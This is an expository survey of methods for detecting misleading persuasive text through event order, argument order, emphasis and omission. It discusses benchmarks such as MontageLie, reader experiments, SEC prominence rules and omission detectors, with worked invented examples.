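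The formula also gives every pair of events the same weight. If the summary had moved only the stones ahead of the tear gas, *S_EO* would be 5/6, although that pair determines who started the violence. In a report with 20 events, the same swap would affect one pair in 190 and lower *S_EO* by about half a percentage point. MontageLie doesn't test swaps chosen to support a conclusion, because a program shuffled its stories at random. An advocate would be more likely to move only one or two important events.

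### How well it detects false sequences

These are the AUCs on MontageLie, in percent:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (counts words shared with the source) | 53.92 | 54.06 | 53.77 | 54.11 | 53.96 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore (checks each sentence) | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
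| Qwen3 32B reading the whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini reading the whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

With the same underlying model, DoveScore averages about 15 points higher than FActScore, which is good evidence that comparing sequences adds information that separate verdicts lack. But DoveScore is only one point better than the same model given the whole text. With 1,303 stories, the margin of error for a single AUC of this size is about two points, so that difference could be due to chance. At the extreme level, DoveScore scores slightly below both whole-text models.

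An AUC of 65% is also too low for most practical uses. If the scores of sound and misleading texts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 10% of the sound texts would catch only about 23% of the misleading ones.

The ROUGE-1 result suggests that some of the success in this table is unrelated to order. ROUGE-1 only counts shared words, yet its AUC is about 54% at every level. People wrote the correct summaries and GPT-4o mini wrote the misleading ones, so the wording probably differs slightly. AlignScore, the best of the sentence-level and claim-level methods that Zheng and colleagues tested before they built DoveScore, also performs about the same across levels, so it may be responding to wording too. DoveScore and the two whole-text models do worse as the shuffling becomes subtler, as we would expect if they respond to order.

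Zheng and colleagues consider the sorting step critical and underexplored. Their sorter arranges the full list of events in one attempt. Comparing two events at a time might be more accurate, but a text with 20 events would need 190 comparisons.

### Results with newer models

The language models that Zheng and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or early 2025, and most were small by the standards of the time. Nobody appears to have published MontageLie results for newer, stronger models, but two studies of related tasks suggest that such models would do considerably better.

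In *Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?*, Eirew, Avisar and colleagues (2026) studied searches for documents that describe a given sequence of events. They collected 6,079 disaster reports and 66 timelines, such as a storm followed by flooding, displacement and relief. GPT-5.2 judged whether a report supported every step of a timeline without clearly contradicting the order. Two of the researchers also labelled 50 pairs of timelines and reports. In half of these pairs, the report supported every step and GPT-5.2 had rejected it only because of the order. Cohen's kappa between each researcher and GPT-5.2 was 0.8, which works out to agreement on about 45 of the 50 pairs.

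The researchers also changed one step in each of 25 timelines, keeping the new sequence plausible, and had GPT-5.2 reconsider 70 reports it had accepted. It reversed its verdict on 86% of them. Most of the rest involved events whose order was ambiguous, and it had been instructed to accept such reports.

This task is easier than MontageLie. The reports average 500 words, and each timeline states the order of events explicitly, whereas a checker of persuasive text has to infer the order from the prose. Still, GPT-5.2 clearly used the order of events.

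The other study, *LongNovel* (2026), tests whether models can detect faulty summaries of fiction, with eight types of error that include wrong times and wrong causes. With sources of about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), DeepSeek V3 had a balanced accuracy of 67%, where guessing gives 50%. The newer DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 83%, and GPT-5.2 74%. These scores combine all eight types, and the errors make statements in the summary false. The improvement therefore shows that newer models are better at comparing a summary with a long source, but they may not be better at noticing when true statements are in a misleading order.

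### Flashbacks and honest reordering

Texts often mention events out of chronological order. Eirew and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which an investigation finds that food poisoning caused a sickness. The sentence mentions the investigation first, although it happened last. A checker of event order therefore has to use dates, verb tenses and general knowledge to work out the chronology a text conveys, then compare it with the source.

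Reversals of this kind are common. In the narratives analysed for *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), 23.9% of the 80,406 pairs in which one event came before the other were told in reverse. Only 90 of the 360 passages told everything in order. A checker that treated the order of telling as chronology would find an average degree of shuffling of about 0.24 in this ordinary prose, more than in MontageLie's extreme stories. If it were strict enough to catch those stories, it would also flag many honest ones.

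About a fifth of all the event pairs in those narratives had a relation other than before or after, such as one event overlapping the other or happening during it. DoveScore's sorter puts all events in a single sequence, so it could report an inversion between two events that have no clear order.

Zheng and colleagues found that existing evaluators gave texts similar scores before and after a change of narrative technique. This is limited reassurance that a checker won't penalise flashbacks, because a checker that ignores order would also give similar scores. Only a checker that uses order risks penalising them.

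The two versions of the restaurant story show how this could go wrong. If the residents ate at the restaurant in June, shortly before they fell ill, the true order is plant, meal, illness, inspection. The plant version mentions the illness before the meal but is otherwise chronological, so one of its six pairs of events is inverted. The restaurant version also mentions the illness before the meal, and it leaves the plant until last, so four pairs are inverted. A checker that compared the order of telling with the true order would give the misleading plant version an *S_EO* of 0.83 and the sound restaurant version only 0.33.

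A better sorter would use the dates and the words "had eaten" and would score both versions 1. That score would be correct for chronology, since the plant did open before anyone fell ill, but the plant version would go undetected.

DoveScore also needs a source with a known chronology. MontageLie provides one, because each source contains the whole story. Zheng and colleagues suggest using DoveScore on medical reports, legal testimony and news about protests. Medical reports look the most promising, since hospitals keep dated records. People often disagree about who acted first at a protest, and a checker that used one side's account as its source would mark down texts that gave a different order.

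### Stricter ways to verify a sequence

An earlier system, *ChronoFact* (Barik, Hsu and Lee, 2024), accepts a claim about several events only if the evidence supports every event and their order. The summary of the protest would fail this test, and adding descriptions of the square would not change that.

ChronoFact extracts events from the claim and the evidence, and matches them by wording, meaning and date. A GPT model puts both sets in chronological order, and a trained neural network predicts whether the two sequences agree. Barik and colleagues tested the system on 3,735 claims built from dated facts, such as the stages of a person's career. They made the false claims by rearranging events, so the test measures how events are arranged, not which events are included.

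ChronoFact achieved a macro F1 of 85.49%, a score that combines precision and recall for each verdict and averages the results. GPT-4o scored 61.93%, and TACV, an earlier system that checks individual events but not the order of the whole sequence, scored 63.42%. ChronoFact's lead over GPT-4o grew from 16 points on claims with three events to 29 points on claims with five.

The comparison probably overstates how well ChronoFact works, because Barik and colleagues trained it on 40,249 claims made by the same method as the test claims. They also joined the events in each claim with "and then", so a claim that puts them in the wrong order is false. The summary of the protest has no such words, and its writer could deny having meant any particular order.

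While preparing their data, Barik and colleagues asked GPT to rephrase their claims, and it sometimes changed the order of events. In one claim, a man worked as a Catholic priest and then studied at a university, but GPT rewrote it so that he studied first. If a sorter made the same kind of change to a misleading text, it would remove the error it was supposed to find.

Under a strict rule, one mistaken verdict can also cause a sound text to fail. In a *LongNovel* experiment, models checked a summary in short pieces and accepted it only if every piece passed. With sources of about 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3's balanced accuracy fell from 68% to 51%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 81% to 83%. *LongNovel* attributes the difference to errors that accumulate when a less accurate model makes many decisions. An all-or-nothing rule for event order therefore makes sense only if the extraction, matching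 and sorting are all very reliable.

Eirew and colleagues found a way to use order without deciding whether each event is true. A language model first puts a document's sentences in chronological order. A smaller model then scores how well each step *i* of the timeline matches each sentence *j*; call this score *M*(*i*, *j*). The method looks for the best set of matches in which later steps match later sentences. If *F*(*i*, *j*) is the best total for the first *i* steps and the first *j* sentences, it is the largest of these three numbers:

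- *F*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *M*(*i*, *j*), if step *i* matches sentence *j*.
- *F*(*i* − 1, *j*) + *g*, if step *i* has no match, where *g* is the adjustment for missing a step.
- *F*(*i*, *j* − 1), if the method skips sentence *j*, which costs nothing because documents often contain unrelated material.

For comparison, the researchers used the same match scores but allowed matches in any order. They measured how high the first relevant report ranked in each of 50 searches, scoring 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, and 0 for anything below tenth. The average was 0.70 when the matches had to follow the timeline and 0.55 when they did not. With a different scoring model, the averages were 0.65 and 0.46. Explicitly instructing existing search models to consider the order of events did not consistently improve their results.

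A fact-checker could borrow this method by using the events of a suspect text as the timeline and a trusted source as the document. A text that matched the source well only when order was ignored would deserve a closer look. But Eirew and colleagues tested the method on document search, and a text could still match well while reversing the one pair of events that matters.

### Causal links

False sequences matter mainly because readers infer causes from them. Some recent checkers try to preserve causal relations when they split a text into claims. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model list the causal and temporal relations in each sentence before it extracts claims. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a procedure in which Llama 3 8B also restores relations that a text omits.

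When the model restores relations, it may add some that the writer never stated. From the plant version, it might produce "30 residents fell ill because the plant opened". A checker could then reject that claim as unsupported, even though the causal link came from the model. *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (2026) counts an exaggerated causal link added by a summariser as a hallucination. The same standard should apply to a checker, which would otherwise penalise honest writers for causal claims they never made.

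Researchers can test whether a verifier detects causal errors by writing one into a claim. *SynClaimEval* (2025) does this with synthetic claims about long documents, including claims that reverse cause and effect. Such claims test a verifier only on causal links that are explicit in the text.

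## Can a checker take account of the order of arguments?

The order of arguments is harder to check than the order of events, because arguments have no dates. Suppose an essay in favour of closing a town centre to cars claims that the air would be cleaner, that shops in a similar town gained customers, and that some disabled residents would have further to travel. An evaluator can use sources to check whether each claim is true, but not to find out which should come first. A checker like DoveScore, which compares a text with a known chronology, therefore has no reference order for this essay. An evaluator needs either a model that has learned how different sequences affect readers, or an experiment on readers.

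### Learning from online debates

In *Persuasive Influence Detection*, Hidey and McKeown (2018) built a model of the first kind using Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view changes awards the successful reply a "delta", so the replies are already labelled. They trained the model on 19,516 replies and tested it on 2,465 others, of which 629 had earned a delta.

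The model makes its prediction in three steps:

1. It turns each sentence into a list of numbers. These represent the sentence's words, the kinds of situation the words describe, and its relation to the sentence before, such as cause or concession.
2. An LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running memory, processes the sentences in order.
3. The model weights the sentences by how much each seems to matter, and predicts whether the poster changed their mind.

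To measure how much sentence order contributed, Hidey and McKeown replaced the LSTM with a weighted average of the sentences. The AUC fell from 75.5% to 73.2%, a small but statistically significant loss. When they gave the full model the original post and some measures of how much its wording overlapped with the reply's, the AUC rose to 82.1%. This context therefore helped nearly three times as much as sentence order.

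The 2.3 points are only a rough estimate of what order contributes. Removing the LSTM left some information about order in the model, since each sentence still carried its relation to the one before. It also made the network smaller and less able to combine sentences, which could have hurt performance for reasons unrelated to order. Training the same model on shuffled replies would have been a cleaner comparison, but Hidey and McKeown don't report one. Their results support the claim that order carries a little information about which replies succeed, which is weaker than their conclusion that the order of a document is crucial to influential writing. The replies also differed in which arguments they made, so the study can't show that rearranging a given reply would have changed anyone's mind.

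### Loan requests and debate trees

*Examining the Ordering of Rhetorical Strategies in Persuasive Requests* (Shaikh, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studied 49,855 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask strangers for loans. About 48.5% of the requests succeeded. Research assistants labelled the sentences in a sample of requests by strategy, such as giving concrete details, promising repayment or being polite. A model then learned to represent each sentence's strategy separately from its content, and an LSTM processed the sentences in sequence to predict whether the request would succeed.

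For each request, the researchers picked out the three consecutive positions that the model weighted most heavily. These are the success rates for the best pattern and the three worst:

| Pattern | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Politeness, politeness, end of request | 82% |
| Concrete detail, impact of the loan, concrete detail | 34% |
| Concrete detail, concrete detail, concrete detail | 31% |
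| Concrete detail, concrete detail, impact of the loan | 27% |

Most of the gap in success rates between the top and bottom of this table reflects which strategies the requests used, which is more a matter of selection than of order. Only the second and fourth rows contain the same three strategies in different orders, and their success rates differ by seven points. That difference may have nothing to do with order, because the requests came from different borrowers who wanted money for different things. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that people who end politely also put more effort into the rest of the request.

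The main text has no comparison of results with and without order. The closest is a comparison with naive Bayes, a simple method that usually just counts words. Naive Bayes had a macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.60, compared with 0.61 for the LSTM model and 0.65 for BERT, a general-purpose language model.

Shaikh and colleagues also edited 974 requests that contained the three worst patterns. Deleting the offending sentences raised the average predicted success rate from 11% to 43%, while adding a polite ending didn't change the rate. But these are the model's predictions, and no lender read the edited requests. Deleting sentences also changes which claims a request contains, so the improvement isn't evidence about order.

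A third study, *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact* (Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie, 2020), examined whether an argument's force depends on the claims before it. It used 47,219 claims from Kialo, a website where users build debates as trees. Each claim supports or opposes the claim above it, and users vote on its impact in that position. The same claim sometimes received different ratings in different places.

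The researchers trained versions of BERT to predict whether a claim had low, medium or high impact. BERT's macro F1 was 51.5% when it saw only the claim and 56.0% when it also saw the three preceding claims. The 4.5-point gain is good evidence that context matters, but the comparison varies which preceding claims BERT sees, so it doesn't measure the effect of their order.

Two of the other versions come closer to isolating the effect of order. Both received up to four preceding claims and encoded each one separately. One combined them in a weighted sum, which ignores their order, and scored 54.7%. The other processed them in sequence and scored 52.4%, hardly better than the version given only the claim. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the more complicated models did worse because there was little data, so this result doesn't show that order is irrelevant, but it also doesn't support the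 idea that a model must represent order to predict impact.

### Recent tools

Newer tools for analysing persuasion mostly record which techniques a text uses. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), for example, uses language models to judge whether each of six strategies is present in a message.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, score a text on 15 dimensions such as evidence, politeness and urgency, using 55 more specific features. Most of the features depend on how often certain words or patterns occur, or whether they occur at all. For a frequency feature with *r* matches per 100 tokens, the score is

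1 − e^(−0.5*r*)

Two matches per 100 tokens give a score of about 0.63, wherever they appear in the text. Only two of the 55 features have rules described as sequential. One detects an acknowledgement of the other side followed by a rebuttal ("I see your point … however"), and the other a statement of commitment followed by proof of action. Moving the sentence about the plant from the end of an article to the beginning would affect neither. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their index under-represents arguments that run across several sentences. The index is modular, so someone could add a better measure of order later.

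### Persuasive arguments and manipulative ones

Even a model that perfectly predicted the effect of order would not necessarily detect manipulation. Posters on Change My View award a delta when a reply changes their mind, and a sound argument is a good reason to change it. A delta doesn't show whether the new belief was justified, and a successful loan request doesn't show whether the lender was misled.

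The features that predict persuasion are often harmless or even desirable. In another sample from the same forum, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found that longer replies and replies that linked to outside sources were more likely to earn a delta. A "manipulation detector" trained on deltas would therefore tend to flag thorough, well-sourced writing. It would also fail to flag misleading text that was too clumsy to convince anyone.

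It would be better to use such a model to score the same claims in several orders and compare the scores, since any differences couldn't come from which claims the writer selected. But the models above learned from texts in the order their writers chose, and none learned from rearranged copies of the same text, so their predictions for unusual orders might be badly wrong. Checking those predictions would require an experiment on people.

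### The reordering test

The experiment is simple in outline. No published study appears to have applied it to AI-written persuasion, so this is a proposed design:

1. The evaluator lists the claims in the text and writes several other versions with the same claims in different, coherent orders.
2. Each reader sees one version, chosen at random.
3. After reading, each reader states a conclusion once, both in their own words and on a scale.
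4. The evaluator compares the average answer for the original order with the average for all the other orders.

If *m*₀ is the average answer for the original and *m*₁ to *m*ₖ are the averages for the *k* alternatives, the order effect is

*D* = *m*₀ − (*m*₁ + … + *m*ₖ) / *k*

Comparing the original order with a single alternative would be easier, but it wouldn't show which of the two had moved readers, because no order is neutral. The average of readers' responses to several orders reasonably approximates what the claims convey when nobody has picked the order for its effect.

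Here is an invented example. The evaluator takes the four claims about the plant and the restaurant, mentions the plant only once to keep repetition out of the test, and asks readers how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the plant caused the illness. The meal has to come after the illness, and the inspection after the meal, so that each sentence makes sense. The plant can go in any of four places:

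| Position of the plant | Readers | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| First (the original) | 300 | 46 |
| Second | 100 | 38 |
| Third | 100 | 33 |
| Last | 100 | 31 |

The average for the three alternatives is 34, so *D* is 12 points. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 17 points. In this imaginary town, opening with the plant makes readers noticeably more suspicious of it.

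Half of the readers see the original because every comparison uses it. If the evaluator had split readers equally among the four versions, they would have needed a third more readers for the same precision.

### How many readers the test needs

The number of readers depends on how small an effect the evaluator wants to find. Let *d* be the true difference divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each side of the comparison needs about

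*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

One side is everyone who reads the original, and the other is everyone who reads any of the alternatives.

| *d* | Points on the scale in the example | Readers on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 | about 100 |
| 0.2 | 6 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | 3 | about 1,570 |

When the effect is half as large, the test needs four times as many readers. Experiments on human readers often found no detectable effect of order, so an evaluator should probably plan for the smaller effects in the lower rows. At *d* = 0.1, testing 100 texts would take 314,000 readings. Even if order had no effect in any of the 100 texts, about five would give a significant result by chance. An evaluator who screens many texts therefore needs a stricter significance threshold, which requires even more readers.

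A study can use fewer readers by asking for their opinion both before and after they read, and adjusting for the first answer. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, this cuts the required sample roughly in half. The method works for familiar subjects such as taxes or vaccines, but not for an outbreak that nobody has heard of. The first question may also make people read more critically than they normally would.

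### Simulated readers

Language models could replace the readers at a tiny fraction of the cost. A developer could describe thousands of imaginary people to a model, have it respond to a version of the text as each one, and collect the answers within hours. But this would precisely measure the model's responses to order, when the developer needs to know how people respond.

Chen, Chen and Li asked eight models to play the original poster on Change My View and decide whether a reply had changed their view. The replies came in 3,016 pairs, one successful and one unsuccessful. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models got between 41% and 46% of the decisions wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

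People also struggle to predict whether a stranger will change their mind. When Hidey and McKeown gave human annotators a similar task on 200 discussions, the annotators were right 57% of the time. The models' low agreement with individual posters therefore partly reflects how hard the task is.

More worryingly, the models responded to different things than people did. Replies that used words absent from the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. The models also agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so averaging over several models would not remove the bias. Chen and colleagues measured nine features of the texts, but not the order of the arguments.

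In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) matched each simulated reader with a real one. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on a basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs before and after showing them three Reddit comments on each subject. Six models then simulated each participant from a description of that person's background, personality and initial opinion.

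On average, the models' predictions were fairly accurate. Only one of the six models, Llama 3.3 70B, showed a statistically significant bias, and it was only about 0.12 points on a five-point scale. Individual predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points. A reordering test compares averages, so large individual errors don't necessarily invalidate it, and a bias that was the same for every order would cancel out.

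A simulated test may still be unreliable. The models' errors on particular topics and sets of comments went in opposite directions, so they offset each other in the overall accuracy. A reordering test usually covers one text, where errors can't offset each other this way. The models also changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Without the participants' real initial opinions, the simulations failed altogether, so an evaluator would have to survey people about the subject first, which removes some of the savings.

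Neither study varied the order of arguments, but there is evidence that models can be very sensitive to it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge legal disputes in which other models argued the two sides. When the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. In almost all cases, this was substantially more than the judges' inconsistency when they received no arguments. *Detecting Winning Arguments* found that models asked to pick the more persuasive of two messages strongly favoured whichever came second.

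In Qiao and Lagnado's mock trial, by contrast, people who judged whole sets of evidence showed no significant order effect. The cases and questions differed, so this isn't a direct comparison. But a panel of models could easily show a large order effect for a text that affects human readers the same way in any order.

Running the reordering test on a few dozen texts with both people and models would show whether the texts with large effects for people also have large effects for models. Until someone does this, simulated readers are useful mainly for trying out the questions and finding versions that don't make sense.

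### Wording, logic and clarity

Changing the order of a text usually means changing some of its words. "However" and "as a result" make sense only after certain sentences, and a pronoun needs something to refer to. If a language model does the rewriting, it may also soften a phrase or add a causal claim, and the test would then measure the effect of the new wording along with that of the new order. An evaluator can estimate the effect of the wording by adding a version that keeps the original order but goes through the same rewriting process. Any difference between this version and the original comes from the wording. Replacing every pronoun with a noun would make sentences easier to move, but repeating the nouns would change the emphasis.

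Logic further limits the choice of orders. A definition has to come before the argument that relies on it, and a reply has to come after the objection it answers. In a Kialo debate, a claim may be unintelligible without the one it supports. The four sentences about the plant could go in 24 orders, but the two requirements in the example left only four. A tightly reasoned essay might have no other coherent order. In that case the test can't be run on its sentences, though a checker may still be able to move whole paragraphs.

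A loosely connected text can be arranged in many coherent orders. Ten independent paragraphs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so an evaluator who wanted to find an effect could choose alternatives that make the original look extreme. Drawing the alternatives at random from the coherent orders would prevent this.

Even a well-run test measures whether the order influences readers, not whether it deceives them. In the invented example, suppose the restaurant version is the original, with the plant last. Its average is 31, and the other three orders average 39, so this order lowers readers' suspicion of the plant by eight points. With the same number of readers, that result would also be statistically significant. A detector that flagged every large order effect would flag both versions, although the claims support the restaurant version's conclusion much better.

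Clear writing can produce a large effect too. If the original explains a difficult case well and the alternatives are confusing, readers will draw a firmer conclusion from the original, and they may be right to. The evaluator could ask a few questions about the facts to check whether readers understood every version equally well.

A text can still be manipulative when changing the order of its claims has little effect on readers. If a reporter mentions only the plant and the illness, readers may blame the plant whichever sentence comes first. The two orders would then give the same result, and the test can't detect what the reporter left out because it changes only the order of the claims.

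## Can a checker measure emphasis, omission and repetition?

A program can count almost instantly how many words of a text are about each fact, but it is harder to decide how many there should be. If 60% of an article is about a plant, the article may be slanted, or the plant may be its subject. To measure emphasis, an evaluator therefore needs a reference, meaning an independent record of the facts the writer could have stressed.

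### What to compare a text with

The JANUS benchmark gives every model the same six facts, which serve as an ideal reference. Evaluators of published text have to find their own reference. They can compare a headline with the article below it, and a news report with other outlets' coverage of the same event.

*Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026), an audit of headlines from 25 French outlets, illustrates why raw counts are not enough. About 35% of the headlines contained at least one device that adds emphasis, most often loaded vocabulary, and a detector that looked only for such devices would flag all of these headlines. The audit measures how far each outlet departs from the whole collection of headlines, separately for wording and for selection. The group of outlets that used these devices most, in 51% of headlines, departed least from the collection in its rhetoric, apparently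 because it used them in much the same mix as everyone else. The weakness of this baseline is that an outlet that exaggerates a danger will look neutral if the whole press exaggerates it equally.

Once an evaluator has a reference, it can use fairly simple signals: where a fact appears, how much of the text it gets, how strong the wording is, and whether it is in the headline or only in the body. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) lists "depth", an uneven share of space or words for one side, as a category of media bias. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (2026) grades the position of events on news homepages as absent, lower page, upper page or lead, where "lead" means the top ten positions. The step from "absent" to "lower page" measures selection, and the other steps measure emphasis, so a single score on this scale would mix the two.

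Editors may also put a story at the top because it matters most, in which case its position is no evidence of slant. *NewsHomepages* (2025) uses homepage layouts to infer which stories editors consider newsworthy.

### A leaflet with nothing left out

Suppose that a clinic knows four things about a knee operation. Of 100 patients, 80 had less pain a year later, and six needed a second operation. Most went home the next day. Of 100 similar patients who only did exercises, 70 had less pain. The clinic prints a leaflet with the headline "Eight in ten find relief after knee surgery" and this text:

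> A remarkable 80 of 100 patients had less pain a year after the operation. Most were back home and sleeping in their own beds the very next day. Six needed a second operation. Exercises alone helped 70 in every 100.

| Fact | Favours surgery | Position | Share of the 40 words | Emphatic wording | In the headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less pain for 80 | yes | 1 | 35% | "remarkable" | yes |
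| Home the next day | yes | 2 | 35% | "very" | no |
| Second operation for six | no | 3 | 12.5% | none | no |
| Exercises helped 70 | no | 4 | 17.5% | none | no |

The text includes all four facts, so its selection has no fault. Under JANUS's formulas, the order score is 1 because both favourable facts come before both adverse ones, and the emphasis score is (28 − 12) / 40 = 0.4.

These scores compare the two sides as if they deserved equal space. An evaluator who disagrees can give each fact its own weight. Let *e*ᵢ be the share of the text that fact *i* gets, and *w*ᵢ the share it deserves. A simple measure of the imbalance is

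gap = ½ × (|*e*₁ − *w*₁| + … + |*e*ₙ − *w*ₙ|)

The gap is the share of the text that would have to move from some facts to others. If the four facts deserve 25% each, the gap is 20%. But someone deciding whether to have surgery probably cares most about the fact about exercises, which suggests that the operation helped only ten more patients in 100. If that fact deserves half the text and the others a sixth each, the gap rises to 37%, although the leaflet hasn't changed. For a patient who has already booked the operation, going home the next day might deserve more space than the exercises.

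Share of text is also a crude signal. "One in ten dies" takes four words, and few readers would overlook it.

### The prominence rule for company earnings

In financial reporting, a regulator has decided which figures deserve prominence. American companies report their results under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), and many also publish their own measures. A common one is adjusted EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, with further items removed at the company's discretion. A company can truthfully report a net loss and a positive adjusted EBITDA for the same quarter. If it gives the adjusted figure, Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K requires it to present the most directly comparable GAAP figure with equal or greater prominence.

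Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have explained what they count as too much prominence. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), last updated in December 2022, gives examples that include:

- putting the adjusted figure before the GAAP figure, or leaving the GAAP figure out, including in a headline
- setting the adjusted figure in bold or larger type
- calling it "record performance" or "exceptional" without an equally prominent description of the GAAP figure
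- giving it a chart or a discussion without an equally prominent equivalent for the GAAP figure

A program could check most of this list by finding the two figures, comparing their positions and typography, and looking for adjectives and charts. SEC staff also enforce the order. Deloitte's *3.4 Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics* quotes a staff comment to a company that had discussed adjusted EBITDA before its net loss, asking it to put the GAAP results first.

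The legal force of that request is less clear. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the regulation requires equal or greater prominence but does not specifically require GAAP figures to go first. That requirement comes from the staff's interpretation, and the SEC says such interpretations are not rules. Under the guidance, prominence also generally depends on the facts and circumstances.

A checker can apply this rule because accounting standards define the GAAP figure and the regulation requires it to be at least as prominent as the non-GAAP figure. The checker doesn't need to decide which figure is more informative to investors. A similar rule could work for other fixed pairs, such as a loan's introductory interest rate and the rate that follows it.

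An open argument has no official list of which facts should be paired. In the story of the plant and the restaurant, the counterpart to the plant's opening could be the shared meal, the bacteria, or the lack of any evidence that the plant discharged anything. Choosing one requires a judgment about what made the residents ill, which is the question the text is supposed to help readers answer.

Equal prominence doesn't stop a report from misleading, either. The SEC's staff say that some adjusted figures could mislead investors even with extensive, detailed disclosure. To cover these wider cases, *AuditFraudBench* (2026) has annotators compare companies' discussions of their results with evidence from enforcement actions and corrected accounts. One example is a company that credits customer demand for its growth without mentioning that it recorded sales too early. The benchmark labels both selective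 emphasis and omitted context "misleading", so it doesn't distinguish how facts are arranged from which facts are included. The evidence it relies on exists only because someone later investigated the company or made it correct its accounts.

### Headlines compared with their articles

Omission is a matter of selection, but its detectors also need to find a reference to compare the text against, and researchers have developed them further. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media. It cites research that people share more than 75% of links without opening them. A headline that leaves out facts is a case of omission for people who never open the article, and of emphasis for those who read on.

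Their benchmark, MM-Misleading, has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading. To label each one, a language model went through these steps:

1. It saw only the headline and picture, and described what happened and what it implied.
2. It read the full article and described the event again.
3. It compared the two descriptions. If the preview left out something that changed the nature of the event, its causes or its emotional tone, the preview was misleading.

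Under this test, missing context matters when it substantially changes a reader's understanding. The method fits *RCMN* (2026), which defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not the message's statements are true.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 labelled the previews independently, and the researchers kept only those the two models agreed on. Three human annotators then checked the 1,000 test previews, and the labels matched their judgements more than 94% of the time. But annotators looking for omissions may notice more than someone scrolling through a feed, so this agreement doesn't show how many ordinary readers the previews would mislead.

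Li and colleagues tested open models that read both pictures and text. They also trained one of the smaller models, Qwen3-VL-8B, to explain its verdicts, and called the result OMGuard. The last column below is calculated from the other two and shows what share of flags would be correct if only one preview in ten were misleading.

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Sound previews wrongly flagged | Correct flags at one in ten |
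|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% | 48% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 71% | 32% | 20% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, thinking | 79% | 40% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 76% | 19% | 31% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 16% | 38% |

OMGuard and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B were both right about 86% of the time on the balanced test. In a feed where most previews are sound, the larger model would be more useful, because about two-thirds of its flags would be correct. Thinking helped the small model catch more misleading previews but also made it treat harmless differences as misleading. All the models would probably do worse on real feeds, since the agreement rule removed the ambiguous previews.

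From the headline alone, the detector still caught 82% of misleading previews and wrongly flagged only 9% of sound ones. Its overall accuracy was about the same as when it also had the pictures, which seems to weaken the researchers' conclusion that detectors need them.

A language model also sorted the misleading previews by cause, using categories that two human experts had drawn up. It attributed 67% to missing background or conditions, and many of these are easy to repair once someone knows what is missing. With at most three extra words allowed per headline, OMGuard found and corrected 75% of the misleading previews, while four untrained models averaged about 40%. Only 17% of corrections succeeded when the researchers supplied the verdict "misleading" without an explanation. An editor would probably also find an explanation more useful than a score.

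### When missing context turns a truth into a half-truth

A political claim usually has no full article beneath it, so a detector has to find the missing context elsewhere. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, built a system called TRACER that works from the conclusion a claim implies. Given a claim and a set of evidence, it proceeds like this:

1. It separates evidence that the claim already presents from evidence that it leaves hidden.
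2. It infers what the claim is meant to make people believe.
3. It lists assumptions that this conclusion needs, and asks whether the conclusion would survive if each were false.
4. It searches the hidden evidence for sentences that support or contradict the assumptions that matter.

The half-truth "Thirty residents fell ill a month after a plant opened upstream" implies that the plant caused the illness. That conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing else the residents shared would explain it. The omitted facts about the meal and the bacteria are critical because they undermine this assumption. The claim also omits the plant's construction cost, but this does no harm.

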